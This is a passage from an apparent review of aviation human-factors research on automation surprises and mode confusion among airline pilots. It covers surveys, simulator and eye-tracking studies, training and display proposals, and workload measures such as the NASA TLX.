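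These answers would be consistent if the automation were clumsy in Wiener's sense. However, the survey statements do not specify a phase of flight, so a pilot thinking of a quiet ocean crossing and one thinking of a late runway change could give opposite answers and both be right. Ratings that crews give after simulated flights avoid this problem because each refers to a particular task.

Captains agreed more than first officers that automation does not reduce workload, with averages of 2.85 and 2.56. A captain is responsible for the whole flight whoever is flying, so automation may relieve a smaller share of the captain's job. Captains also had far more total flying hours. Pilots with more total hours were more likely to agree, while those with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to. The difference between captains and first officers may therefore partly reflect what each pilot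 was used to before.

### The surprises pilots described

Because ratings don't show what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and published the results in 1992. The 135 who replied, about 15 per cent, averaged 944 hours on the aircraft and 7,714 hours in total. They rated versions of Wiener's two statements, then described as many surprises they had experienced and modes they poorly understood as they could.

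About 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent that there were modes they did not understand. Sarter and Woods say that this basically replicates Wiener's result, but their 45 per cent is more than twice his figure. Experience probably accounts for some of the gap. Among the 104 pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before, 54 per cent said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had.

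The low response rate makes these percentages a poor guide to the whole fleet, because pilots with an incident to report have more reason to reply. About 90 pilots agreed that the automation surprised them. The true share would be about 10 per cent if none of the 752 pilots who did not reply would have agreed, and about 95 per cent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone do not narrow the range.

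The pilots' descriptions are more useful. Sarter and Woods left out anything that only one pilot mentioned. The table sorts their thematic groups by the five-step scheme. It splits their 38 reports on VNAV logic and calculations into 29 about the path or the controls and 9 about descents that did not start.

| What pilots described | Reports | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that the CDU rejected | 54 | Entering |
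| VNAV paths they could not picture, or abrupt VNAV control | 29 | Choosing the mode |
| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 | Choosing the mode |
| Features they rarely used | 14 | Choosing the mode |
| Switching between VNAV and the panel's descent modes | 11 | Choosing the mode |
| Flight director commands that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 | Unclear |
| Keeping track of the active targets | 10 | Unclear |
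| Too many methods for one task | 10 | Choosing the mode |
| VNAV not starting the descent | 9 | Entering, where the cause is known |
| A new value on one CDU page that did not carry over to another | 9 | Entering |
| The VNAV speed descent mode | 8 | Choosing the mode |
| An approach mode that would not disengage | 6 | Choosing the mode |
| Partial system failures | 3 | Execution |

In this classification, 106 of the 202 reports concern choosing a mode or misjudging how it would behave, 72 concern entries, and three begin with an equipment failure. Of the 72 entry reports, 54 are about inputs the system rejected, not wrong values it accepted. These rejections often occurred while pilots were trying to enter a new altitude restriction under time pressure, and some contributed to altitude violations.

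None of the groups in Sarter and Woods's survey covers a wrongly calculated weight or speed. Such errors were not necessarily rare, because a survey about surprises mostly collects errors that pilots notice, and a wrong weight that the FMS accepts may never surprise them.

One crew did not discover a programming omission until after their aircraft failed to descend on schedule. They had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the CDU. When they reached the top of descent shown on the display, with VNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle all on, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, they had passed the descent point and their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.

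Once the crew started the descent, the FMS used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. The speed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the descent caused an air traffic control alert. The error, a missing entry, did no harm in cruise but led to a serious deviation because the crew discovered it late and the automation then corrected for it aggressively. This fits the prediction that errors in instructing the automation grow large before anyone notices them, though it is a single case, and one that a pilot chose to report.

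A similar delay occurs when pilots lower the cruise speed on one CDU page and expect the descent page to follow. If the new cruise speed is below the stored descent speed, the aircraft accelerates at the top of descent, although the pilots expect it to slow down.

In another case, a controller asked a crew on final approach, at low altitude, to stop descending and turn left 90 degrees. The autopilot had already captured the approach path, and neither altitude hold nor heading select would replace the approach mode, so the crew turned off all the automatic flight systems. They knew what they wanted the aircraft to do but not how to cancel the automation's previous instruction.

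Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in a ground trainer. Late in the course, the crews had the same kinds of difficulty as the surveyed pilots, including trouble with uncommanded mode changes and with picturing the VNAV path. The survey is therefore less likely to reflect only the complaints of unusual pilots. The observations also helped prepare for a later simulator study of mode awareness.

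All these pilots flew Boeing aircraft with similar design philosophies, so in 1992 it was unclear whether the 737 reports described glass cockpits in general or only Boeing's designs. Researchers therefore also collected reports of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority to act on its own, and asked them how they monitored it.

### How often pilots say they check

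Surveys can also ask pilots about their own habits. In AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana reported how 276 pilots at one American airline answered 20 questions, mostly about how often they check the automation. He drew the questions from more than 560 incident reports. For each habit, the pilots chose one of six frequency bands, from 0–15 per cent of the time to 86–100 per cent.

About 89 per cent of pilots rated themselves in the top band for checking the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance, and 75 per cent for checking performance data such as weights and takeoff speeds. When starting a descent or levelling off, 76 per cent said they almost always watched the mode. This fell to 54 per cent after a late runway change or similar event that required reprogramming the FMS. Only 20 per cent said they almost always checked the mode after an interruption such as a cabin problem,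 and 38 per cent said they did so less than half the time.

Pilots' checking is weakest after disruptions, when a mode or stored restriction is most likely to have changed without their noticing. Late runway changes also take up attention. About 36 per cent of pilots said they fixated on the FMS in roughly half or more of the busy situations that required reprogramming.

Bhana attributes the differences to the airline's manual. Pilots gave nearly uniform answers about checking the route and the modes, for which the manual has clear, emphatic instructions. Their answers varied widely on checking the mode after an interruption, which the manual barely covers. He concludes that good written procedures reduce complacency.

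But pilots would produce much the same pattern if they reported what the manual told them to do. In the 1998 survey, Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they always consulted the mode annunciations. Several admitted that they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Bhana guaranteed anonymity and asked for honest answers, which should help. His stated error of 5.8 percentage points covers only the chance variation in a random sample and does not account for inaccurate answers or for which pilots volunteered.

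Pilots' opinions of their own manual skill should be read with similar caution. In Bhana's sample, 93 per cent were confident or very confident that they could turn off the autopilot and autothrottle and fly by hand in any weather. Yet in another pilot survey published by Flight Safety Foundation, 33 per cent of 105 answers called declining flying skills a significant issue, and one pilot complained that too many co-pilots relied on automation. Concern has continued, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes an international survey on manual flying whose organisers shared results in 2025 and planned another round.

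### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed 200 questionnaires from airline pilots in the Netherlands. The researchers recruited the pilots through their union, pilot websites and briefings before flights, and asked about the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?" From the answers, they estimated that each pilot has about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month.

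Most of the surprises were minor. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. The researchers estimated from the frequency and severity of the surprises that a pilot would have one serious enough to report about once every three years.

Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, built on the Dutch survey and questioned 145 pilots. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions a year, with more among the less experienced. Mode confusion is only one source of surprise, so a lower figure than the Dutch survey's would be expected. Pilots found the VNAV modes the most confusing, and VNAV had also topped the list in the 737 survey thirty years earlier. They reported the most trouble in the final stages of flight.

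The agreement on VNAV is more reliable than the yearly figures. Pilots may forget small surprises within days, which would make the estimates too low. Those who remember a striking one are more likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would make the estimates too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Counting the events as they occur would avoid both problems but would need observers or recordings.

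Automation surprises can be demanding even when they are rare. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, 92 commercial, military and private pilots rated events that had startled or surprised them. Automation surprises were among those with the highest workload, along with system malfunctions and severe turbulence. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed airline pilots about using a method for managing such events in normal operations.

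### Two explanations of surprise

De Boer and Dekker also used the Dutch answers to compare two models of why surprises happen. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model focuses on attention. When automation works well for a long time, pilots come to trust it too much, so they check it less and miss what it is doing. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 model focuses on interpretation. Pilots fit what the aircraft does into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they have to form a new one.

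Prevention depends on which explanation is right. If pilots trust the automation too much, airlines should train them to be more vigilant. If pilots misunderstand a complicated system, airlines should look at its design and prepare crews for ambiguous situations.

| Question | Attention model predicts | Interpretation model predicts | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust in the automation? | Yes, often considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a marked reduction |
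| Who or what revealed it? | A warning or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had a warning and 5% heard from a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge of the automation | 63% blamed a malfunction, 24% a wrong input and 19% lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the interpretation model fits on all three points. Their statistical tests for trust and discovery support this less than they appear to, because they show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options. Almost any real opinion would produce that result, including some that would fit the attention model.

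Pilots named themselves as the one who discovered a surprise about 18 times as often as they named a colleague. This is odd because airliners have two pilots, so when one notices a surprise, the other should often remember a colleague pointing it out. Both pilots may notice at once, or a pilot may count an event as a surprise only if they were personally surprised. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that people may remember themselves as the one who solved the problem.

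The percentages for causes are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. The paper gives 12 per cent for too much trust, which is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked, but those 38 mentions are 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunctions must be a share of the surprises, because 63 per cent of 315 would be more than 180. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of the surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the reverse of what the interpretation model predicts.

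De Boer and Dekker take the answers of the 63 per cent who blamed a malfunction as evidence that those pilots misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft equipment seldom breaks. That is plausible, and it would trace most of the surprises to the choice of mode, whereas the answers taken literally would trace them to the machine's execution. Pilots cannot always tell the difference from the cockpit, since a faulty system and a working one they misunderstand can behave in the same unexpected way. Comparing their answers with maintenance records from the same flights would show how many of the malfunctions were real.

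## Simulator experiments on mode awareness

A simulator lets researchers put every pilot in the same difficult situation, which a survey cannot do. After surveying 737-300 pilots, Sarter and Woods wrote the problems that pilots had described into a single scripted flight and had 20 airline pilots fly it. They published the experiment in 1994.

Fourteen of the pilots already flew the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the type and had never flown a glass cockpit, although they averaged more than 5,000 hours in other aircraft.

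### A scripted flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco

Each pilot acted as pilot flying for about 60 minutes, with the quiet parts of the flight sped up. Sarter and Woods used a fixed-base trainer, which has working instruments but does not move. A simple laboratory task would have left out the competing work of a real flight, and a full-mission simulator cost more and offered motion and an outside view that they did not need. An instructor in the other seat played both the pilot monitoring and the air traffic controller. An observer behind them recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures.

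The script contained routine programming tasks, such as a route change or a holding pattern, along with events and questions that tested whether the pilot could predict what the automation would do. The researchers asked most of the questions in quiet phases without stopping the simulation, so that pilots would apply their knowledge in flight and not just recite it.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. More than 14 showed gaps in each of seven other tasks:

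| Task | Pilots who got it right |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Predict the mode annunciations during the takeoff roll | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew the altitude |
| Cancel the approach mode once it has captured the path to the runway | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
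| Explain how VNAV controls speed in its two kinds of descent | 9 knew it for one kind, 8 for the other |
| Say where each kind of VNAV descent ends | 12 knew it for one kind, 9 for the other |
| Explain what happens if the glideslope signal fails | 54% knew it above 1,500 feet, 15% below |

In a VNAV descent, the autopilot holds either the stored path (a path descent) or a speed (a speed descent). The glideslope is the radio beam that marks the vertical path to the runway. The study's percentages cannot be out of 20 pilots, because 54 per cent of 20 is not a whole number. They fit seven and two pilots out of 13, so some pilots probably never faced that question.

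Only the glideslope failure happened in the simulator. For the other six tasks, pilots told the researchers what they would do or what they expected to see. The results are therefore better evidence of what pilots understood than of what they would have done.

### The aborted takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at about 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the thrust levers back, select reverse thrust and brake by hand, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

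On the 737-300, the effect of this omission depends on the speed. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the levers towards takeoff thrust. At 64 knots it changes to throttle hold and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. A pilot who follows the common answer at 40 knots would therefore see this sequence:

1. The pilot pulls the levers back to idle.
2. The autothrottle still has takeoff thrust as its target, so it moves the levers forward again.
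3. The engines speed up while the pilot is trying to stop.
4. If the brakes slow the aircraft, it never reaches 64 knots, where throttle hold would have left the levers at idle. The autothrottle keeps pushing until someone disconnects it or holds the levers back.

The same three actions would work at 80 knots, so the omission is a mode error in the strict sense. In the five-step scheme it counts as an error in choosing the mode, because the thrust target is right for a takeoff and the autothrottle follows its rules.

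When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised that they had forgotten it. Two were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand "just in case". Of the four who had disconnected it without prompting, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff, and that another three understood but did not use what they knew. They call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can recite but does not apply when it matters.

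In a real emergency, a pilot who had practised the drill often enough might press the disconnect switch without having listed it beforehand, and a startled pilot might forget a step he had named calmly. Some participants argued afterwards that they could always hold the levers back, but Sarter and Woods doubted this because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to guard them. The low speed makes the error less dangerous. An aircraft at 40 knots has about a twelfth of the energy it has at 140, and most of the runway is still ahead, so a crew who notice the levers moving should have room to correct the mistake.

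### Modes that pilots could not predict or cancel

The crew check the autothrottle during takeoff by reading its annunciations, N1 and then THR HOLD. Of 20 pilots, five expected to see both, 12 mentioned only one, and three could predict neither. Only one could give the entire sequence of mode annunciations for the takeoff roll. A pilot who does not expect an annunciation is unlikely to notice when it fails to appear.

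Late in the flight, the researchers asked each pilot what they would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude to avoid traffic. By then the autopilot had captured both the glideslope and the localizer, the radio beam that gives sideways guidance to the runway. On the 737-300, a pilot can cancel the approach mode by pressing the takeoff/go-around switches, by turning off the autopilot and both flight directors, or by retuning a radio. Thirteen pilots knew at least one of these methods, but seven of them also suggested one that would not work.

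The wrong answers were sensible guesses. Six pilots would have pressed the approach button again, five would have chosen another vertical mode, and four another lateral mode. Choosing a new mode replaces the old one on most of the panel. The approach mode is an exception, as a crew in the earlier survey discovered on a real flight, but nothing on the panel indicates this.

In Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment, the glideslope failed at about 3,000 feet. When this happens on the aircraft they studied, the glideslope indicator and flight director bars disappear from the main display, and the aircraft keeps its current rate of descent. The only warning flag appears on the standby attitude indicator, a small backup instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking at the main display. Sarter and Woods did not time them, but at 700 feet per minute,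 an ordinary rate for an approach, an aircraft at 3,000 feet reaches the ground in a little over four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

### What airline experience changed

Trainees entered a new target without engaging a mode to pursue it far more often than experienced pilots did. Five of the six trainees made this error, nine times in all (1.5 per trainee). Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each (about 0.14 per pilot).

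In seven of these 11 cases, the pilot entered all the data correctly and then activated nothing. In the other four, the pilot started the manoeuvre with a panel mode, programmed the CDU, and forgot to switch to LNAV or VNAV. Ten of the 11 omissions involved LNAV or VNAV. The buttons for these modes are on the mode control panel, away from the CDU where pilots enter the data, and Sarter and Woods suspect that the distance contributes to the error.

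In the experiment, experienced pilots and trainees showed major differences on only three tasks. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew that the automation reverts to level change when a vertical speed climb is too steep, but none of the trainees did. All 14 experienced pilots could program an unplanned descent from cruise, compared with one of the six trainees.

The third difference concerned a controller's instruction to fly away from a radio beacon along a given bearing. LNAV flies only towards a waypoint, so a pilot who wants to use it must remember this rule and create a point farther out along the bearing. None of the trainees realised this was necessary, and half of the experienced pilots also had difficulty. Together these groups make 13 pilots, which conflicts with the finding that fewer than six had trouble intercepting a bearing, unless that finding counts success by any method.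 Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots preferred a simpler mode on the panel that follows the beacon's signal, which avoids the problem.

Airline flying seems to correct errors whose results are frequent and easy to see. A pilot who dials in an altitude but forgets to select a climb mode finds out within seconds, because the aircraft does not climb. A pilot who misunderstands how the autothrottle behaves at 40 knots might fly for years without abandoning a takeoff at that speed, and so not discover the mistake. Sarter and Woods give a similar explanation and add that weak feedback from the displays makes it hard to learn even from situations that do occur.

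One result does not fit this explanation well. Five of the 14 experienced pilots and three of the six trainees engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Every flight ends in an approach, so experienced pilots should have learned long ago to lower the altitude first. The set-up may have contributed, because the instructor handled the altitude knob as the other pilot would, and participants may have assumed he had already set it.

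Sarter and Woods also report that the trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their figures support this only for the beacon task, in which five of the six chose LNAV. For a climb to 5,000 feet with a speed restriction, all six trainees chose level change on the panel. Five of them chose it for a descent from 29,000 feet to avoid traffic, whereas 11 of the 14 experienced pilots programmed VNAV. The experienced pilots said they had time to use the CDU at that height and did not want to switch modes again later. Near the ground, most of the experienced pilots used the panel, which takes less time and attention.

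After the flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took such comments, and the number of errors, as a sign that surveys understate the problem, since pilots cannot report gaps they are unaware of. They are probably right, but their comparison with the survey is loose. In the survey, pilots reported whether they understood the modes in general, while the scenario tested them on points the researchers had picked because they were troublesome. Even a pilot who judged his own knowledge fairly would do worse on those points.

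### Later aircraft and the pilots' eyes

Mode errors and automation surprises also occurred in a newer design, the Airbus A320. In 2000 the same researchers published a full-mission simulation of the aircraft, in which pilots fly a whole flight with all the usual duties. The A320 also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because its systems act more independently and affect one another more closely. This result casts doubt on the idea that designers can cure mode confusion by giving the machine more authority.

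Neither study could show whether pilots missed a mode because they did not look at its annunciation or because they looked but did not understand it. Sarter, Wickens and Randall Mumaw of Boeing therefore recorded where pilots looked. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a fixed-base simulator, with an experimenter as the other pilot.

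Most of the planted events were requests a controller might make, such as a runway change that deleted the takeoff speeds or a turn that took the aircraft off its stored route. The researchers also changed mode annunciations artificially to see whether the pilots noticed, and made the glideslope fail. After the flight, they tested what the pilots knew about the automation.

The results, published in 2007, showed that pilots watched basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes.

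In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe an event during cruise in which the automation was in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds altitude and does not start down at the top of descent. Pilots should have restored VNAV PTH, which follows the stored path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not know the cause.

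The remaining seven apparently never looked at the label. If the four who acted had seen it, then 13 pilots looked and about 30 per cent of them responded correctly. At the same rate, getting the other seven to look would have produced about two more corrections. By this rough estimate, teaching pilots to look at the annunciations would have fixed only a small part of the problem. Inattention and misinterpretation, the two explanations of surprise in the Dutch survey, both seem to have caused failures in this event, with misinterpretation causing slightly more.

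Eye-tracking alone cannot show what a pilot has noticed, because a person can look at something without taking it in. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may be listening to a complicated clearance while their eyes rest on a display. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers following the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Pilots may also notice a change at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it.

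According to Flight Safety Foundation, Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied what 18 pilots thought about while using automation in a 747-400 simulator. Mumaw and Billman report that in later work on missed callouts, Casner and Schooler found that pilots sometimes thought about something other than what they were looking at. Pilots may have some control over this, and hold such thoughts back when they expect monitoring to matter for a short period.

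Mumaw and Billman consider the pilot's control actions the best single measure, since a correct action usually means the pilot noticed and understood the problem. They recommend combining this measure with eye movements, what pilots say, and a test of pilots' knowledge. Mohrmann (2014), at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, also combined measures of pilots' behaviour and performance in an experiment on automation awareness.

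### Recovering from a surprise

A crew that catches a mistake quickly can usually undo it, so recovering from errors matters as well as preventing them. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, had twelve 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario beside a co-pilot working with the researchers. The scenario included events meant to push the aircraft off its intended path and show how pilots got it back.

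The pilots completed the flight successfully, but their methods varied considerably. The way the displays presented information delayed their discovery of a disturbance, and it had become more severe by the time they responded. This supports the prediction that crews find errors in instructing the automation late and that the errors grow in the meantime. However, the study had no comparison with hand flying, so it cannot show that crews find these errors later than handling errors.

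Pilots rarely tried to work out why the disturbance had happened. Nikolic and Sarter attribute this to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and lack of time. Pilots are right to put the aircraft back on its path first, but a pilot who never finds the cause learns nothing that would prevent the next surprise. This may help explain why the experienced 737 pilots still had such large gaps in their knowledge.

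### Training meant to reduce mode confusion

Most airlines had been teaching pilots which buttons to press. Mumaw argued that they also needed to teach why a mode exists and when to use it, because pilots were learning a limited set of procedures without the understanding they needed to reason about anything else. Airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job, where the displays give little feedback and there is no teacher. Boeing planned to write material on vertical path control for the 757 and 767 that airlines could add to their courses, and then to check whether it improved pilots' performance.

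Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach the system. Woods and Sarter also observed that competition pushes airlines to use any improvement in training to shorten the course, leaving pilots no more skilled than before. A better training method could therefore work in an experiment but do little for the pilots trained with it.

In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues tried to define exactly what a pilot has to know. They described everything the autopilot can do as a combination of five outputs: an altitude target, a speed target, a vertical speed target, what thrust controls and what pitch controls. Some combinations share an annunciation. On the autopilot they modelled, the same one appears whether the aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode towards the selected altitude or flying away from it.

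Their web-based tutor shows a working mode control panel and flight display, asks the pilot to carry out air traffic control instructions, and corrects mistakes immediately. On-screen labels describe what each control will do at that moment, and they change as the aircraft approaches its target altitude. During the capture, for example, the label on the vertical speed wheel warns that turning it will cancel the level-off, as it did for the MD-88 captain.

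The tutor also draws the region in which the capture will begin. The autopilot levels off along a curve with a vertical acceleration of about 0.03 *g*, or 0.97 feet per second squared. For a rate of climb *v* and an acceleration *a*, the height it needs is approximately

*h* = *v*² / 2*a*.

At 1,000 feet per minute, or 16.7 feet per second, the capture starts about 140 feet from the target altitude. Doubling the rate quadruples this distance, so it is about 580 feet at 2,000 feet per minute and about 2,300 feet at 4,000. The tutor shows pilots where the capture starts, which is the information Degani and Heymann said they lacked. But it gradually removes its extra labels and markings to prepare pilots for the real cockpit, where the displays still do not show this point. Pilots trained this way may have a better feel for where the capture starts but will still have to estimate it.

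Sherry and colleagues planned to compare pilots trained with the tutor and pilots trained from the usual manuals. Both groups would have to choose the right actions and predict the autopilot's behaviour in a simulated flight. The paper reports no results, so it does not show what pilots gain from the tutor. The tutor's content is likely to be accurate, since its rules come from the autopilot's own software.

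Ordinary flying experience does not reliably provide this knowledge either. Mauro and colleagues found that neither pilots' flying hours nor the source of their automation training predicted how well they explained the five cases of surprise. In their table, 83 per cent of pilots consistently gave acceptable explanations of why an aircraft had flown through the localizer, but 21 per cent did so for why VNAV had missed an altitude restriction. (The abstract's range of 19 to 86 per cent appears to give numbers of pilots as percentages.) The localizer case has an equivalent in hand flying, since a pilot who turns too late will also overshoot. To explain the VNAV case, a pilot would need to know about calculations that the FMS does not display. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, which targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches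 a target or fails to.

Pilots may improve simply by spending another session in the simulator, so a fair test of training needs a comparison group. Hörmann, Soll and colleagues (2003), in *ESSAI*, compared eight Airbus A319/320 crews trained in situation awareness with eight crews that flew an ordinary training session, and assessed both groups before and after. The situation awareness training combined an interactive DVD, a decision game and simulator sessions with guided discussions afterwards. With so few crews, differences in skill between them can hide a modest effect of training. The programme also covered awareness of the whole flight, so even a clear gain would not show that crews understood the modes any better.

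NASA's more recent work also treats monitoring as more than reading annunciations. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reviews training in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport. It argues that monitoring is sensemaking rather than scanning, in which pilots build a picture of what the aircraft is doing, use it to decide what to check, and update it. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study of how well pilots monitored the flight path before and after training in this approach. The same project produced *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021).

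The 747 results support the change of emphasis, because nine pilots had looked at the right label without knowing what to do about it. But sensemaking training helps with a particular mode only if the pilot knows how that mode behaves. A pilot who believes that VNAV ALT will start the descent by itself can question what the automation is doing and still misunderstand it.

### Changing the displays

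The simulator results suggest some specific fixes. A failed glideslope could trigger a warning on the main display, so that pilots would not have to notice an empty space. The panel could show which controls will cancel the approach mode. Sarter and Woods asked for an interface that shows pilots their options when they have to intervene quickly. The tutor's changing labels do this, but only in a training program.

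*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) recommends displays that predict the flight path the automation will follow. In many of the incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied, the automation had done what the pilots programmed, and the pilots noticed the error only when the aircraft was well off its course, altitude or speed. A predictive display could show such an error earlier if it used the same rules as the autopilot. It would help less with the 40-knot takeoff, where the problem is what the thrust levers are about to do.

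Mumaw expected new flight-deck designs to take longer than training. He argued that they would improve safety only if manufacturers put them on aircraft already in production, since new models would make up only a small part of the fleet for years. A manufacturer that changes the panel on an existing type also has to consider pilots who fly both versions in the same week. The survey's rejected entries show how even small differences can cause problems.

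### How far the results apply

The samples are small. In the 737 experiment, 16 of the 20 pilots left out the autothrottle. If they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent, which is still enough to show that the misunderstanding was common. The comparison between 14 experienced pilots and six trainees is much weaker, and only very large differences, such as the one in forgotten modes, deserve much confidence.

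The pilots were also not a random sample. All came from one airline and volunteered, some after its training department approached them. Volunteers may be more interested in automation than their colleagues, in which case the results would understate the problem.

Planted events let researchers compare pilots, but the choice of events also determines how many errors they see. Sarter and Woods chose situations that had already caused trouble, so their 70 per cent describes performance on hard questions, not the rate of error per flight. The situations are realistic enough. Trippe and Mauro found that in 73 of the 140 surprises caused by pilots' own errors, the pilots had been trying to comply with a controller's instructions, much as the simulator scripts required.

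Missing an artificial annunciation is weaker evidence of poor monitoring than missing a real mode change. If the label changes but the aircraft keeps flying as before, a pilot who glances at the label may reasonably trust the aircraft's behaviour instead. The VNAV ALT event is more convincing because the mode was real and the aircraft did fail to descend.

Most of the experiments also tested one pilot at a time. An instructor, an experimenter or a researcher's accomplice sat in the other seat and would not normally catch mistakes as a colleague should. This probably makes the errors look more persistent than they would be in service, although two pilots with the same training may well share a misunderstanding. According to Woods and Sarter, simulator failures are far more common than accidents partly because similar breakdowns in airline service are occasional and usually happen in harmless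 circumstances, and because crews have learned to work around the automation's weaknesses.

The 737-300 and the 747-400 both date from the 1980s. The percentages from the 1990s may well be out of date, since pilots now meet automation earlier in their careers and airlines have changed their courses. But some of the rules that confused the pilots remain in the 737 MAX. It keeps the reversion to level change that none of the 737-300 trainees could explain, and its panel altitude can still override VNAV.

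Mumaw, Billman and Feary reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration expected failures in monitoring the flight path to become worse as air traffic control procedures grew more complicated. Airlines have become interested in using eye-tracking for training. In a study described by PsyPost, a program used eye movements to tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring with 97 per cent accuracy. The most useful clues were how long and how often a pilot looked at a tracking task. A future cockpit might use such data to detect that a pilot is overloaded and hand some tasks, such as radio calls, to an automated assistant. Detecting a misunderstanding would be much harder, because a pilot who has misread a mode may still be looking in the right place.

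## Experiments that measured workload

Sarter and Woods tested what pilots understood about the automation but did not measure their workload. To test the idea of clumsy automation, an experiment has to compare workload in each phase of flight under more and less automation. Few experiments have done this, and their results appear to conflict.

### How researchers measure workload

Researchers ask pilots to rate their workload, give them a second task to do while flying, or record bodily signs such as heart rate.

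The best-known rating method is the NASA Task Load Index (TLX). After a flight, the pilot rates six things from 0 to 100, and then goes through the 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The weight *w* of a scale is the number of times the pilot picked it, from 0 to 5. If *r* is the rating, the overall score is

workload = Σ(*w* × *r*) / 15.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, for a pilot who has just dealt with a late runway change:

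| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990 / 15 = 66. A plain average of the six ratings would be 53, because it would include the low rating for physical demand, which this pilot considered irrelevant. A pilot fighting heavy controls in turbulence could also score 66, so researchers have to check the separate scales to see whether automation has replaced one kind of work with another.

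In simpler methods, pilots give a single rating. On the ten-point Bedford scale, they judge how much spare capacity they had. On the modified Cooper-Harper scale, they answer a series of questions that leads to a number. Gil, Kaber and colleagues (2012) chose the modified Cooper-Harper scale for *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* because pilots in an earlier study had found the six TLX ratings confusing.

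All ratings depend on memory. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* that people who rate their own awareness after a task tend to forget the periods when it was poor, and to rate it highly if the task went well. Workload ratings probably have similar faults. A single rating for a 45-minute flight also blends five hard minutes with 40 easy ones.

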